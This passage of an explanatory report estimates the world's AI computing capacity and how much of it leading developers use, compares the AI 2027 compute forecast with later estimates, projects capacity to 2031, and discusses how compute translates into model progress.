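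Observers can also look for the data centers directly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that, by September 2026, Epoch had found 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. The other 56% could be in smaller or less visible buildings, or partly in storage, so the count can confirm that many shipped chips are in use, but not that most are.

Power is a poor substitute for H100e when chips differ in efficiency. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, puts China's share of the world's AI capacity at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work.

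### Who gets to use the chips

Five large companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Much of it serves their cloud customers, or runs systems that choose ads and posts. The leading AI developers used less than half of the world's operating capacity, by the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026):

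| AI developer | Capacity used in December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 million to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 million to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 million to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 million to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 million to 0.70 million |

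These add up to 6.1 million H100e. Assuming a one-quarter lag, that is 38% of the 16 million that were running. With a two-quarter lag, the share would be just over half.

OpenAI's figure is among the better supported. The company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted this to H100e using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing gives 1.64 million H100e, 6% less than Epoch's conversion.

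A developer's computing capacity can grow without any new shipments. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with part of another site. Colossus 1 alone provides about 280,000 H100e, equal to nearly a quarter of the capacity Anthropic had five months earlier. The deal did not increase the world's total capacity.

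This is how OpenAI could roughly quadruple its capacity in 2025 while the world's capacity only tripled. But no developer can grow faster than the world total forever. Epoch gives the example of two developers that together start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple it every year while the total triples. They reach 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, their growth depends almost entirely on how many chips the industry can make.

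### How the AI 2027 forecast compares with what followed

Dean wrote his compute forecast in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves extremely fast. He based his shipment forecast on the same supply limits that chip analysts use. Given the supply of packaging and high-bandwidth memory, he expected chip production to grow 1.65-fold a year. He also expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year, so total computing capacity would grow about 2.25-fold a year.

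| Measure | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 6.7 million sold |
| Added in 2025 | 11 million H100e | 13.3 million sold |
| Stock at end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 12 million to 16 million running |
| Power needed at end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | About 30 gigawatts |
| AI data center spending in 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year |
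| Stock at end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | 40 million to 60 million |

Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was only 10% below Epoch's estimate of chips sold, but two errors partly canceled out. He overestimated the starting stock and underestimated its growth in 2025, expecting it to grow 2.1-fold when it actually tripled.

The range for 2026 comes from Epoch, which suggested in May that 70% growth in AI spending would lead to two- to threefold growth in capacity. Dean's figure of 40 million is at the bottom of that range. If the stock reaches 53 million instead, it has to grow only 1.9-fold in 2027 to reach the 100 million Dean forecast for the end of that year.

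He was further off on electricity. His figures imply about 830 watts of data center power per H100e at the end of 2025, while OpenAI's disclosure implies about 1,100 watts, a figure that probably excludes cooling. He also thought a shortage of processor wafers was very unlikely before 2028, but 3-nanometer wafers became scarce in 2026. His forecast of total capacity still held up, partly because companies spent far more than he expected.

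Other predictions in *AI 2027* depend on this forecast, such as how many copies of an AI system a leading company could run. Those predictions could be wrong even if the compute forecast is accurate, because they also depend on how capable the systems become.

### A projection to 2031

In 2026, Europe 2031 published a newer projection that draws heavily on Dean's work. In this projection, the capacity of the world's AI data centers grows from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 gigawatts by 2031. Growth averages 1.65-fold a year, but slows from 2.2-fold at the beginning to 1.25-fold at the end.

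The projected slowdown is due to a shortage of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The projection assumes the industry will have about 700 of them by 2031. If chipmakers used these machines only for AI chips, they could produce enough for 780 to 870 gigawatts of new capacity from 2026 onward. Half of the machines' time would be enough for 390 to 430 gigawatts, slightly more than the projection needs.

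This calculation shows that 370 gigawatts is physically possible, but companies may not build that much. They would also need memory, packaging, power plants and customers. The half share is an assumption too, and phone and computer makers would have to give up much of their current supply if AI chips took more.

Computing capacity would grow faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. Leading chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If the average installed chip improved at that rate for five years, a twelvefold increase in power would provide about 66 times as much computing capacity, or 2.3-fold growth a year. The average may improve more slowly if companies keep older chips in service longer.

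### From hardware to model progress

More computing capacity doesn't lead to better models at a fixed rate. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable available. Kaplan added that outsiders' estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high.

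A training run of that size needs only a small part of a large developer's hardware. At 40% of peak 8-bit speed, 100,000 H100e could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days. If Anthropic could use all of its estimated capacity at the end of 2025 together, it could finish the run in about 30 hours, or 0.3% of a year. With 16-bit arithmetic, both times would roughly double.

Developers use the rest of their capacity to run models for customers, test ideas and generate training data. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between R&D and serving its models. A developer that doubles its capacity may serve twice as many customers without training a larger model. Forecasters can therefore predict chip shipments correctly and still misjudge how fast training runs grow if they assume that both grow at the same rate.

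Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. One reason may be that researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A chip shortage could then slow algorithmic progress as well as limit the size of training runs, and the two effects would be hard to separate. If developers dropped their least promising experiments first, a 20% cut in their computing would slow progress by less than 20%. The effect could be larger if they took the whole cut from research to avoid reducing service to paying customers. A company that splits its computing evenly between research and customers would then lose 40% of its research computing.
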